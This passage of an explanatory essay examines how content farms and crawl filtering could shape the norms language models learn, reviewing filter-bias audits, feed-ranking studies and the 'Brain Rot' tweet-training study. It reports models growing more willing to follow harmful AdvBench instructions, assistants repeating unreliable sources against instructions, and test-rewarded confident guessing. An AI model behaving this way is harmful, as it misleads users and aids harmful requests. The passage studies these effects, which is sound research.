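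Crawls are so large that even a filter with a low miss rate can let through a lot of nonsense. If a crawl held a million pages of nonsense and the filter missed 3.0% of them, 30,000 would survive. Whether that matters depends on how much other text survives and on how a model responds to small amounts of nonsense.

### What rewriting preserves

Some developers rewrite weak pages instead of dropping them, as Su and colleagues did for Nemotron-CC. The rewrite then determines which parts of a page survive. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase documents one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia. Some documents contained a fluent claim that one company or product was better than a rival. Others contained artificial text, such as a run of random characters or a question repeated word for word.

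The fluent claims survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, according to a second language model that checked for them. The random characters survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, and the repeated questions in 1.0% of 310. The rewriting model was asked to paraphrase, not to check facts, so it did roughly what it should have by removing the noise and keeping the meaning.

If a farmed article claims that worried owners prefer a certain brand of dog bed, the claim has a good chance of surviving when the article is rewritten in the neutral tone of an encyclopedia. A model trained on the rewritten version might be less likely to copy the sales style, but a later quality filter would also be less likely to detect the advertising. Graf and colleagues tested short comparisons of brands, so claims about people's preferences could survive at a different rate.

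### What the filters remove by mistake

Filters also discard text by people who weren't farming content. In an early study of this problem, *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and took one other page from each site. They ran ten language and quality filters on these pages and compared the results by the owners' interests, occupations and locations.

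The heuristic filters used for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 16% of pages from counsellors' sites and 42% from jewellery designers' sites. A collection that started with equal numbers of pages from each group would be 59% counsellors' pages and 41% jewellery designers' pages after filtering. By subject, the filters removed 19% of pages from legal sites, 40% from online shops and 47% from sites about women's fashion. Some of the missing shop pages may have been farmed. But Lucy and colleagues read a sample from the heavily filtered groups and found lists of product names and specifications from sites that seemed to rely mainly on pictures. Without its photographs, a real craftswoman's page can look much like an affiliate page.

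The differences between regions were smaller. The same rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. The language filters also rejected some English text from places where people mix English with other languages on the same page.

The effect on dialect can be much larger. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used software to estimate how many documents in 12 training corpora contain African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2 (which has little filtering), 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. If these estimates are right, the educational filter was roughly 30 times less likely to keep a FineWeb page containing this variety than other FineWeb pages. They also tested 16 filters, and most were more likely to keep the variety of English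 associated with white Americans than African American Language, especially among song lyrics and social media posts.

C4's word filter dropped every page containing a word from a list of mainly sexual terms. Estimates by Deas and colleagues imply that it kept about 63% of documents in African American Language, compared with 92% of documents overall, reducing the dialect's share of the corpus by about a third.

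However, the software often mistook other text for African American Language. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts at every level of the software's confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. Some of the apparent dialect in loosely filtered corpora is therefore probably keyword text, and part of the steep fall in FineWeb-Edu may come from removing it. Some of the posts that looked genuine came from companies' social media accounts. A looser filter lets in more text that resembles the dialect, but it may not bring back much everyday speech.

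A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters for toxic or sexual text and three guardrails, which are programs that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs. The test sentences came from a Common Crawl sample and mentioned people's gender or origin. The word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. All three guardrails showed differences in the same direction, so text about the same groups could be removed from the training data and then blocked when the model is in use.

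These percentages cover only sentences that had already set off at least one of the four filters, so they do not give the chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person would be removed. The results also differed between the word list and some other filters. A list of slurs, for example, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people. In the most extreme result, the sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America. A rate that high suggests that these sentences were mostly of one kind, perhaps repeated sexual advertising, and it is weak evidence about other writing on the region.

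Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. For example, Dolma's toxicity classifier had flagged an explanation of how doctors examine warts, which might be useful to people who have them. But the sample was chosen to include many cases where the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not the error rate for a whole crawl. The students were also judging whether the text was harmful, not whether somebody had written it for clicks. They wanted to keep some advertisements for escorts because removing them would make sex workers less visible, though a filter for farmed content might reasonably drop the same text. All four filters also made the opposite mistake, passing a string of "for sale" phrases that advertised cannabis sweets.

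### Useful pages with low scores

Developers who rely on quality scores can also miss pages that would improve a model's abilities. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) studied an Amazon web corpus divided into 200 bands by quality score. Developers often train mainly on the top band. The researchers instead labelled pages on separate traits, including how much reasoning they contain, how educational they are, how quickly they date, and how closely they are tied to one place or culture. They then trained models on different selections of pages and measured how well the models predicted the answers to test questions.

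The researchers' best overall filter kept pages with at least a modest educational level, a fair amount of reasoning, and information that does not go out of date. It kept only 10.3% of the second-highest tier, bands 191 to 199. When they applied it to bands 150 to 190, which developers often discard, the selected pages gave 11% to 12% lower prediction error on two coding tests than the unfiltered top band. The lower bands therefore contained a good deal of useful text despite their low overall scores. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the top band also improved when the researchers removed pages that would go out of date.

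General how-to guides count as "completely evergreen" under the new timeliness filter, so the dog guide would pass, while most news would fail. Farms have long favoured such articles because one page can attract searches for years. The new filters' reasoning requirement might still exclude the dog guide.

When Varshney and colleagues kept only pages with no ties to a place or culture, their models improved on mathematics and coding but did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This filter removes regional news, restaurant reviews, local government notices and descriptions of festivals, from which a model could also learn what people in a particular place do, enjoy and expect of one another. None of the tests measured how the filter affected the norms the models learned.

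### Why a stricter cutoff can trade one distortion for another

The two kinds of error are connected because most quality filters rank pages on a single scale. Suppose a classifier gives an encyclopedia entry 0.9, the dog guide 0.5, and a personal post about a nervous dog, written in dialect, 0.3. Any cutoff that removes the guide also removes the post. A cutoff of 0.4 removes only the post, and one of 0.6 removes both.

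Real groups of pages overlap, so a stricter cutoff usually removes more of both farmed and personal writing. The table shows how many of 1,000 pages remain after a loose filter and after a strict one. The survival rates, which are invented, are 50%, 40% and 60% for the loose filter and 5%, 2% and 15% for the strict one.

| Kind of page | In the crawl | After the loose filter | After the strict filter |
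|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed | 100 (10%) | 50 (8.8%) | 5 (3.9%) |
| Personal and informal | 100 (10%) | 40 (7.0%) | 2 (1.6%) |
| Other | 800 (80%) | 480 (84.2%) | 120 (94.5%) |

Under the strict filter, the share of farmed pages falls from 8.8% to 3.9%, but the number of farmed pages for every personal one doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5. This ratio matters most on subjects that other kinds of pages rarely cover. Textbooks and encyclopedias contain plenty about the anatomy of dogs but much less about how people feel when a neighbour's dog barks all night. Farmed pages could make up a larger share of the text on the second subject after strict filtering, even though the corpus contains less farmed text overall.

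Wettig and colleagues' measurements give some evidence for this trade-off, since FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed nearly as large a share of writing about personal relationships as of spam. Their categories do not cover why a page was published, so the figures do not show how much of the removed writing was itself farmed.

A loose filter may keep more text that makes constant selling and keyword-filled titles seem normal. If the filter strictly selects for educational text, the model may learn about ordinary life mostly from people who write like teachers.

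Developers can reduce the conflict by using information other than a quality score. In the Slovak corpus, the stricter settings would have discarded 48% of the other documents and kept most of the farm. A rule that drops the two Firebase domains removes the whole farm and keeps everything hosted elsewhere, including informal writing. However, it also removes any genuine Slovak sites on those domains, and somebody has to find the farm first.

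## How the content of a corpus could become a model's norms

Some farmed text gets past the filters and into training. The argument that it then distorts learned norms has three premises:

1. Farmed content over-represents what holds people's attention, compared with what they would choose on reflection.
2. Next-token training makes a model reproduce the frequencies in its corpus.
3. The model infers what people want from those frequencies.

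If all three are true, a model trained on enough farmed text will learn a view of what people want that is skewed towards whatever holds their attention. The first two have good support in a qualified form. The third, the step from frequencies to wants, is the weakest.

### What holds attention and what people endorse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform can misjudge its users even if its only aim is to make them happy. It gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips while wishing that the host had put it somewhere else. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it. In the paper's mathematical model, each viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self decides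 whether to visit at all, and whether to stay when the last item didn't appeal to the impulsive self.

Let v be an item's average value to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else the viewer could do with the time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability c, and the impulsive self feels a pull with probability m. The expected length and value of a visit are then

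length = 1/(1 − c) + m/(1 − m)

value = (v − W)/(1 − c) − mW/(1 − m).

The first term in each formula covers the items the viewer wants. The second covers the items the viewer then watches on impulse, which take up time and have no benefit to the viewer.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. In one feed, c is 6/7 and m is 0, so viewers watch seven items on average and gain 3.5. In another, c is 4/5 and m is 2/3. Viewers again watch seven items on average, but gain only 0.5. A platform that records only the length of visits cannot distinguish these feeds.

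If the platform keeps raising m in the second feed and changes nothing else, visits lengthen to 7.5 items. At that point a visit is worth nothing to viewers, and they stop coming. This limit probably protects people less well from farmed content, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that viewers can estimate beforehand what a visit is worth. A toddler on autoplay can't do that, and someone who opens an unfamiliar site from a search page would find it difficult.

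Attention can also be a sign that content is valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely refill when guests finish it. Their model shows that engagement can diverge from value, but finding out how often it does requires data.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The ranking favoured tweets that Twitter's software predicted the person would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For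 each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table compares the ranked tweets with the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers about chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference for ranked tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
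| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Engagement and stated wishes can therefore differ, depending on the subject.

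Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A model that learned exactly what people endorse would therefore also learn some of their partisanship. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also captured their timelines at only one moment, so it did not measure lasting effects.

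Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values of 715 American users of the site, now called X, with the values expressed in their feeds. They recruited the users in 2024, asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts from their feeds. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts that X's ranking promoted. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat study.

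People mostly liked and reposted material that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies caused the mismatch.

Neither study examined farmed content. Farms copy whatever earns clicks and watch time, so their output should also lean towards what gets attention, but this is an inference. It is most plausible for videos and headlines. Someone who searches for "how to calm a nervous dog" has stated a wish, and a farm article written for that search reflects it fairly well. The lean towards attention is more likely to be in the article's headline, padding and sales links. Farms also leave content online that failed to attract an audience,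 which dilutes the lean.

### What next-token training reproduces

Pretraining scores a model by its cross-entropy, also called log loss. After a stretch of text x, the average loss is

L = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x), over all possible continuations y.

Suppose 30% of the headlines on some subject in a corpus continue with attention bait, such as a promise to reveal a secret. A model that gives bait a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency of bait in the corpus, whether or not readers liked the bait.

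In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a base model as an approximation of its training distribution and note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. They argue that pretraining does leave the model calibrated in the narrow sense that the total probability it gives to the texts it rates as likely is close to their true share of the training distribution. But a model that rated every possible text as equally likely would also meet this standard. This kind of calibration therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned how often bait appears in each setting.

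Longer outputs can drift further from the corpus. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, because a model can only score low if it gives some probability to everything in the corpus. When the model writes, however, it predicts each token from the ones it has already written, so errors build up. Earlier research found that a model's uncertainty grows as its output gets longer. A model could therefore produce clickbait headlines at the same rate as its corpus and still write articles unlike those in the corpus.

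Post-training then deliberately changes the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues give the example of confident guessing, which persists in assistants because most tests award no points for "I don't know". The scoring explains much of this habit, in addition to how often people on the web guess. The claim about corpus frequencies therefore applies mainly to base models.

### Why the share for a given prompt matters most

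A corpus mixes many sources, and the best prediction is a weighted average across them:

q(y|x) = Σ P(s|x) p(y|x, s), over all sources s.

P(s|x) is the probability that text x came from source s, and p(y|x, s) is how often that source continues x with y. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this form, with abstract "concepts" in place of sources, to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples.

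Suppose attention bait has a probability of 0.8 in farmed text and 0.1 elsewhere. If farmed pages supply 5% of the text that fits a prompt, the model should give bait a probability of

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

If they supply 60%, the probability is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

Farmed text can make up a small share of a corpus but most of its text on some subjects, so a small overall share is little reassurance about those subjects. Suppose 5% of a corpus is farmed, which makes the odds of farmed to other text 1 to 19. If a prompt is equally common in both kinds of text, 5% of its occurrences are in farmed text. If it is 28.5 times as common in farmed text, the odds become 28.5 to 19, and the share rises to 60%. "How to massage a dog that is emotionally stressed" may be such a prompt, since few people other than content-farm writers have covered the subject.

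How often bait appears in the finished text also depends on how the software uses the model's probabilities to choose an opening. If it always takes the more probable of two openings, bait never appears when its probability is 0.135 and always appears when its probability is 0.52. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, bait appears in 13.5% and 52% of cases, respectively.

The wording of the prompt also changes the weights. Xie and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of training text, that a model which fits its corpus exactly converges on the right concept as the prompt supplies more examples, if that concept differs enough from the others. Similar arithmetic applies to sources. If each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to appear in farmed text as in other text, five such sentences multiply the odds by 32 and raise a 5% farmed share to about 63%. Five sentences that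 are half as likely to appear in farmed text would lower it to less than 0.2%. A user who writes like a content farm will therefore tend to get farm-like text from a base model.

### From frequencies to what people want

The argument so far supports the claim that more bait in the relevant text makes a model more likely to produce bait. A claim about the model's picture of people needs another step. When someone asks what dog owners want from an article, the model predicts an answer, and the best guide to that answer is text in which people discuss what readers like, rather than a count of headlines. Such text includes plenty of complaints about clickbait. News reports about Elsagate, for example, describe the videos as something parents did not want.

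Farmed pages can affect these answers more directly by making claims about people, for example that every worried owner needs a calming bed. If hardly anyone has written about what owners of nervous dogs want, the model has to generalise from what publishers offer them, and the balance of farmed and other pages matters more. The inference from how often something appears to what people want is probably strongest on such subjects, but researchers have yet to test this prediction on farmed content.

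### Whether a model can keep farmed habits apart

The main objection to the argument is that a model can learn which habits belong to which kind of source and keep them separate. Models train on thousands of murder mysteries without treating murder as acceptable. They could likewise learn that clickbait is typical of content farms, and write it only when the context calls for it.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this kind of separation by training a small network on an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second type believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The encyclopedia had 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels for the authors. The network still learned to distinguish the types of author instead of blending their beliefs into one set. A simple classifier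 could identify an article's type of author from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy, and setting the network's starting state to the average for the first type made it produce that type's statements 89% of the time.

Andreas argues that language models partly infer the beliefs and desires of the people who wrote a text. If so, a model would most naturally learn from a bait headline that its writer wants clicks, which is true, rather than that readers want bait. But the web is much harder to sort than the toy encyclopedia, because some of its sources are more common than others and they aren't cleanly separated. Andreas also acknowledges that automated processes produce some text without any intention that a model could infer.

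*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an assistant can know how content farms write without writing that way, because a helpful assistant and a content-farm writer are different characters. The theory also predicts that training on an answer strengthens the kinds of character that would give it, so padded, sales-heavy examples in post-training could make the Assistant more like a content-farm writer in general. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the theory explains assistants' behaviour.

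A good reply to the objection is that fiction usually looks like fiction, while content farms try to look like ordinary publishers. Text extraction also removes many of the cues a human visitor would use to spot a farm, such as crowded advertisements and a suspicious layout, and standard training usually leaves out the web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that people judge a document partly by its source, while language models process a meme about Apple's chief executive the same way as a biography of him. Developers can put the addresses back, which Gao and colleagues found makes models easier to steer.

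A rough calculation shows what poor recognition could do. Take the prompt for which 60% of the matching text is farmed, and suppose the model can distinguish only half of that text from ordinary pages. Of every 100 pages, it treats 30 as farmed and the other 70 as ordinary. Those 70 consist of 30 disguised farm pages and 40 genuine ones, so their rate of bait is

(30 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1) / 70 = 0.4.

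Even when a user clearly asks for an ordinary article, the model would then give bait a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1.

This example probably exaggerates the problem for bait, because a model can recognise a farm page by the promise of a secret in its headline. Less obvious habits, such as recommending a purchase at the end of an otherwise sensible guide, are harder to isolate. If farmed text does change learned norms, its polite and fluent pages may therefore have more effect than the grotesque ones.

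Recognising a bad source also doesn't guarantee that a model will disregard it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave assistants questions about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. In one task, the only answer was in an unreliable document, such as fan fiction, labelled with a web address and mixed with 15 irrelevant pages. The researchers told the assistants to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if unsure. Every assistant failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable answer in nearly every case. Yet the same assistants could say which sources were better when asked directly.

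The assistants did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. They generally did worse on 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing a Reuters article with one from an unreliable site. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that similar writing styles made these pairs harder, although the real articles also differed from the invented documents in other ways. The assistants date from 2025 or earlier, and the test supports the reply only indirectly because it measures how they use documents in a prompt, not what they learn in training.

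### Templates that count many times

Farms can also change how often a recommendation appears in a corpus by repeating it. Suppose 60 people have each written a guide for owners of nervous dogs, and six of them recommend a calming bed. A farm then publishes 40 guides from one template, all recommending the bed. The recommendation now appears in 46 of 100 guides, although only seven of 61 publishers made it. A model that learns from these pages will give the recommendation a probability close to 46%, as if nearly half the publishers had made it.

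Deduplication helps if the guides are almost identical. In experiments cited in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), it reduced the amount of training text that models reproduced from memory. But if the guides are worded differently enough to escape deduplication, the model might never repeat a sentence from them and still learn the pattern they share, in which a guide about a worried pet ends with something to buy.

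A template repeated with different subjects could teach a model to apply the pattern to new ones. For example, the phrase "Finger Family" followed many different subjects in the titles of children's videos. A model trained on those titles could learn to predict the phrase after animals that no channel has used yet. Similarly, a model trained on a content farm's recommendations of a product to owners of dogs, cats and rabbits may extend the recommendation to owners of other animals. No study found so far isolates the effect of repeated templates on learned norms, so this is an inference from how next-token training works.

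### Norms from earlier models

When a language model writes a content farm's articles, the model's habits enter the next corpus. Visokay and colleagues conclude from the growth of AI-generated text that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions, style and norms of newer ones. They measured how much of this text there is but did not measure its effect on any model.

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 2% of human-written articles, and post-training makes an assistant use it 10 percentage points more often than its base model does. The first base model learns the human rate of 2%, and the assistant built from it uses the phrase 12% of the time. If that assistant writes 24% of the next corpus and people write the rest, the next base model will learn a rate of

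0.76 × 2% + 0.24 × 12% = 4.4%.

If developers repeat the cycle with the same proportions, the base model's rate levels off at about 5.2%. If AI text made up half of each corpus, the rate would level off at 12%. These figures are illustrative, partly because Visokay and colleagues' 24% is a share of pages rather than tokens.

The inherited habits need not involve attracting attention. They could be habits the assistant acquired in post-training, such as a cheerful tone or excessive caution. An assistant trained to write plainly could even put less bait into a farm's articles than a freelancer would. Inheritance can therefore strengthen or weaken the bias towards attracting attention, depending on the model and the farm's instructions.

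Newer models also learn from descriptions of older ones. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* points out that the first chatbots had no training data about the character they were supposed to play, while today's models have plenty of text about how language models behave. There is some evidence that models follow these descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding documents about how AI systems behave to the training data changed the models' choices.

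Model collapse is a different process, in which rare material disappears because developers train each model mainly on the output of the one before. A phrase that occurs in one document in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 documents. If it is absent, a model trained only on that sample has no examples of the phrase to learn from, and neither does the next model if it is trained only on the first one's output. Variety shrinks over several generations. Inheritance can add a habit in a single generation while the rest of the corpus stays as varied as before. Fresh human text can put rare phrases back into the corpus, but it only dilutes an inherited habit. In the example with 24% AI text, the stock phrase settles at more than twice its human rate even though people write 76% of every corpus.

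## What happened when models were trained on high-engagement posts

The closest test of this argument so far used tweets instead of farmed pages. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models suffer something similar to "brain rot", a popular name for the harm that trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. They further trained four existing models on popular or attention-seeking Twitter posts. They then tested how well the models reasoned and handled long texts, whether they followed harmful instructions, and how they answered a personality questionnaire. The latest version of the paper has a more modest subtitle, "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X".

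### Two definitions of junk

The team started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition uses only token and reaction counts. A junk tweet has fewer than 30 tokens, the median length, and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined, which puts it among the most popular 3%. A control tweet has more than 100 tokens, which is true of only 1% of tweets, and no reactions.

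Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled each tweet as junk or high-quality based on its text. Under its instructions, junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait, repetitive promotion, very brief posts without context, and posts that show off holidays or perfect relationships. High-quality tweets had to be accurate, thoughtful or educational.

The quality definition is closer to farmed content, but the labels were rough. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, in an earlier version submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that three human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 107 of 141 tweets (76%), or 0.49 after correction for chance. If the same rates hold in the training data, a human reader would consider roughly two-thirds of the junk set and a fifth of the control set to be junk. The contrast between the two sets would then be about half of what the labels suggest.

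Each training set had about 1.22 million tokens. The engagement definition also selects tweets by length, so its junk set needs more than 40,000 tweets to reach that total, while its control set needs at most 12,200. The junk set therefore contains over three times as many text endings.

The four models had already been trained as assistants. They were Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and three Qwen models from Alibaba with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion. The researchers continued pretraining them on next-token prediction, with three passes through each set. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection, so that it would respond properly to test questions. They also gave the original Llama model this fine-tuning before testing it, so any difference between it and a tweet-trained version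 should come from the continual pretraining.

### Results for Llama 3 8B

In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions after writing out its steps. In the long-text test, it must find or combine facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens of other material. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o rates how harmful the model's response to each one is. In the personality test, TRAIT, the model reads descriptions of situations and chooses an action for each.

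| Test | Original model | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Quality: control | Quality: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with written steps | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

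The most striking figure in the study is the rise in the psychopathy score, but about half of that rise also occurred in the control group. Training on long tweets that nobody had liked raised the score by 37.5 points, and replacing them with short, popular tweets raised it by another 36.0.

Defining junk by engagement gives a clearer result on the other main tests. Training on the control tweets lowered Llama's reasoning score by 5.1 points, and training on junk lowered it by 14.9 points more than that. On AdvBench, the control tweets raised its risk score by 6.6 points and junk raised it by 20.8.

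Under the quality definition, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Junk lowered reasoning by 8.9 points compared with the control, but raised AdvBench risk by only 0.6. The control tweets, which GPT-4o-mini had judged accurate or thoughtful, raised that risk from 61.4 to 83.8, almost as much as the junk did. Junk also made the model more agreeable and slightly less narcissistic. Mislabelled tweets could partly explain why the effects were weak, but not why some changes went in the opposite direction.

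### How much came from junk

Further training can weaken an assistant's earlier training, whatever the text is about. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models became easier to attack with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment or coding data. The rise in AdvBench risk after training on ordinary tweets is therefore not surprising.

Xing and colleagues checked for such general effects with two more sets of the same size. One came from C4, the filtered web corpus, and the other was a random sample of tweets.

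| Test | Original model | C4 web pages | Random tweets | Engagement junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with written steps | 77.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages produced about half of junk's total effect on reasoning and on AdvBench, but only 16% of its effect on long texts. Training on random tweets produced about half of junk's effect on reasoning and more than three-quarters of its effect on AdvBench and on long texts.

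Xing and colleagues take the random sample as evidence that the damage does not depend on using extreme tweets. This is a fair conclusion, and it matters to anyone who plans to update a model with scraped posts. But it also means that much of the damage comes from tweets in general. Choosing short, viral tweets added 9.6 points of harm on reasoning and between 5 and 6 on each of the other tests. The comparison does not cover personality, so it's unclear how much random tweets or web pages would have changed the psychopathy score.

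### Popularity and length

The engagement definition combines two features, and the team also tested each separately on Llama. The figures are the differences between the junk and control results.

| Test | Popularity only | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with written steps | −16.6 | −10.0 |
| Long texts | −13.7 | −16.9 |
| AdvBench risk | +6.4 | +28.6 |

A tweet's popularity affected the models' reasoning more than its length did, but length had more effect on how well they handled long texts. The two effects differed most on AdvBench, where training on short tweets raised the risk more than four times as much as training on popular ones. This counts against the idea that training on engaging posts erodes a model's ethics, since AdvBench is one of the study's two measures of ethical norms and popularity barely affected it.

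The effect of popularity on reasoning is harder to dismiss. The model never received the number of likes, so popularity can only have affected reasoning through differences in the tweets' wording or subjects. For example, popular tweets may contain more jokes, slogans and flat assertions. Xing and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong answers by type. In the most common type, the model gave no reasoning, even though the prompt asked it to think step by step. A model trained on short tweets of any popularity got 402 questions wrong and skipped its reasoning in about 120 of them. The model trained on short, popular tweets got 501 wrong and skipped its reasoning in about 375. Both training sets consisted of very short texts, so length alone does not explain the difference, although the popular tweets may have been shorter on average.

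Most tweets give an opinion without the steps that led to it, and the trained model answered science questions in the same way. This is the best evidence in the study that a habit passed from the posts to the model's writing, and it is roughly what next-token training should produce.

### Uneven doses and a changed control group

The researchers mixed engagement junk with control tweets in different proportions to test whether more junk did more harm, as it usually should if junk causes the damage.

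| Share of junk | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with written steps | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

As the share of high-engagement posts in the training mix rises, reasoning declines steadily. AdvBench risk jumps between 20% and 50% and then levels off, while the psychopathy score dips at 50% before jumping. When junk is defined by quality instead of engagement, the psychopathy score is 25.8 with no junk, falls to 9.3 at 80% junk and rises to 46.1 at 100%, and reasoning shows no harm until the mix is entirely junk.

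A model trained on a mix with 20% junk scored almost the same as the control on all four tests in the table. This is somewhat reassuring about small amounts of viral text, but an earlier version of the paper reported an AdvBench risk of 91.6 at 20% junk, compared with 68.6 in the latest version. Both versions defined junk the same way, but the earlier one allowed control tweets to have up to 500 reactions, while the latest allows none.

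The change also affected the main comparison. With the old control tweets, Llama's AdvBench risk score was 77.6, which was 11.2 points below the junk-trained model's. With the new ones it is 68.0, or 20.8 points below. The psychopathy score at 50% junk fell from 57.2 to 29.4. If the choice of unpopular tweets can change scores this much, a single run at each proportion is weak evidence about the shape of the curve.

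The revisions also sensibly softened the claims. The ICLR submission called data quality "a causal driver" of declining ability, while the latest version calls the social effects of data a possible causal driver. It also limits the findings to Twitter posts and the models tested, and leaves open whether they apply to other platforms. No independent replication has turned up so far, so the study's own controls and revisions are the best guide to which results are stable.

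### The other three models

Llama's results are not typical of all four models. Each cell gives the scores for the original model, the engagement control and engagement junk, in that order.

| Model | Reasoning with written steps | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 / 72.1 / 57.2 | 61.4 / 68.0 / 88.8 | 2.2 / 39.7 / 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 / 88.4 / 83.5 | 37.8 / 45.6 / 44.4 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 1.1 |
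| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 / 37.3 / 31.4 | 67.0 / 71.0 / 88.0 | 9.5 / 9.7 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 / 87.7 / 86.4 | 23.2 / 40.8 / 46.4 | 21.5 / 1.8 / 2.1 |

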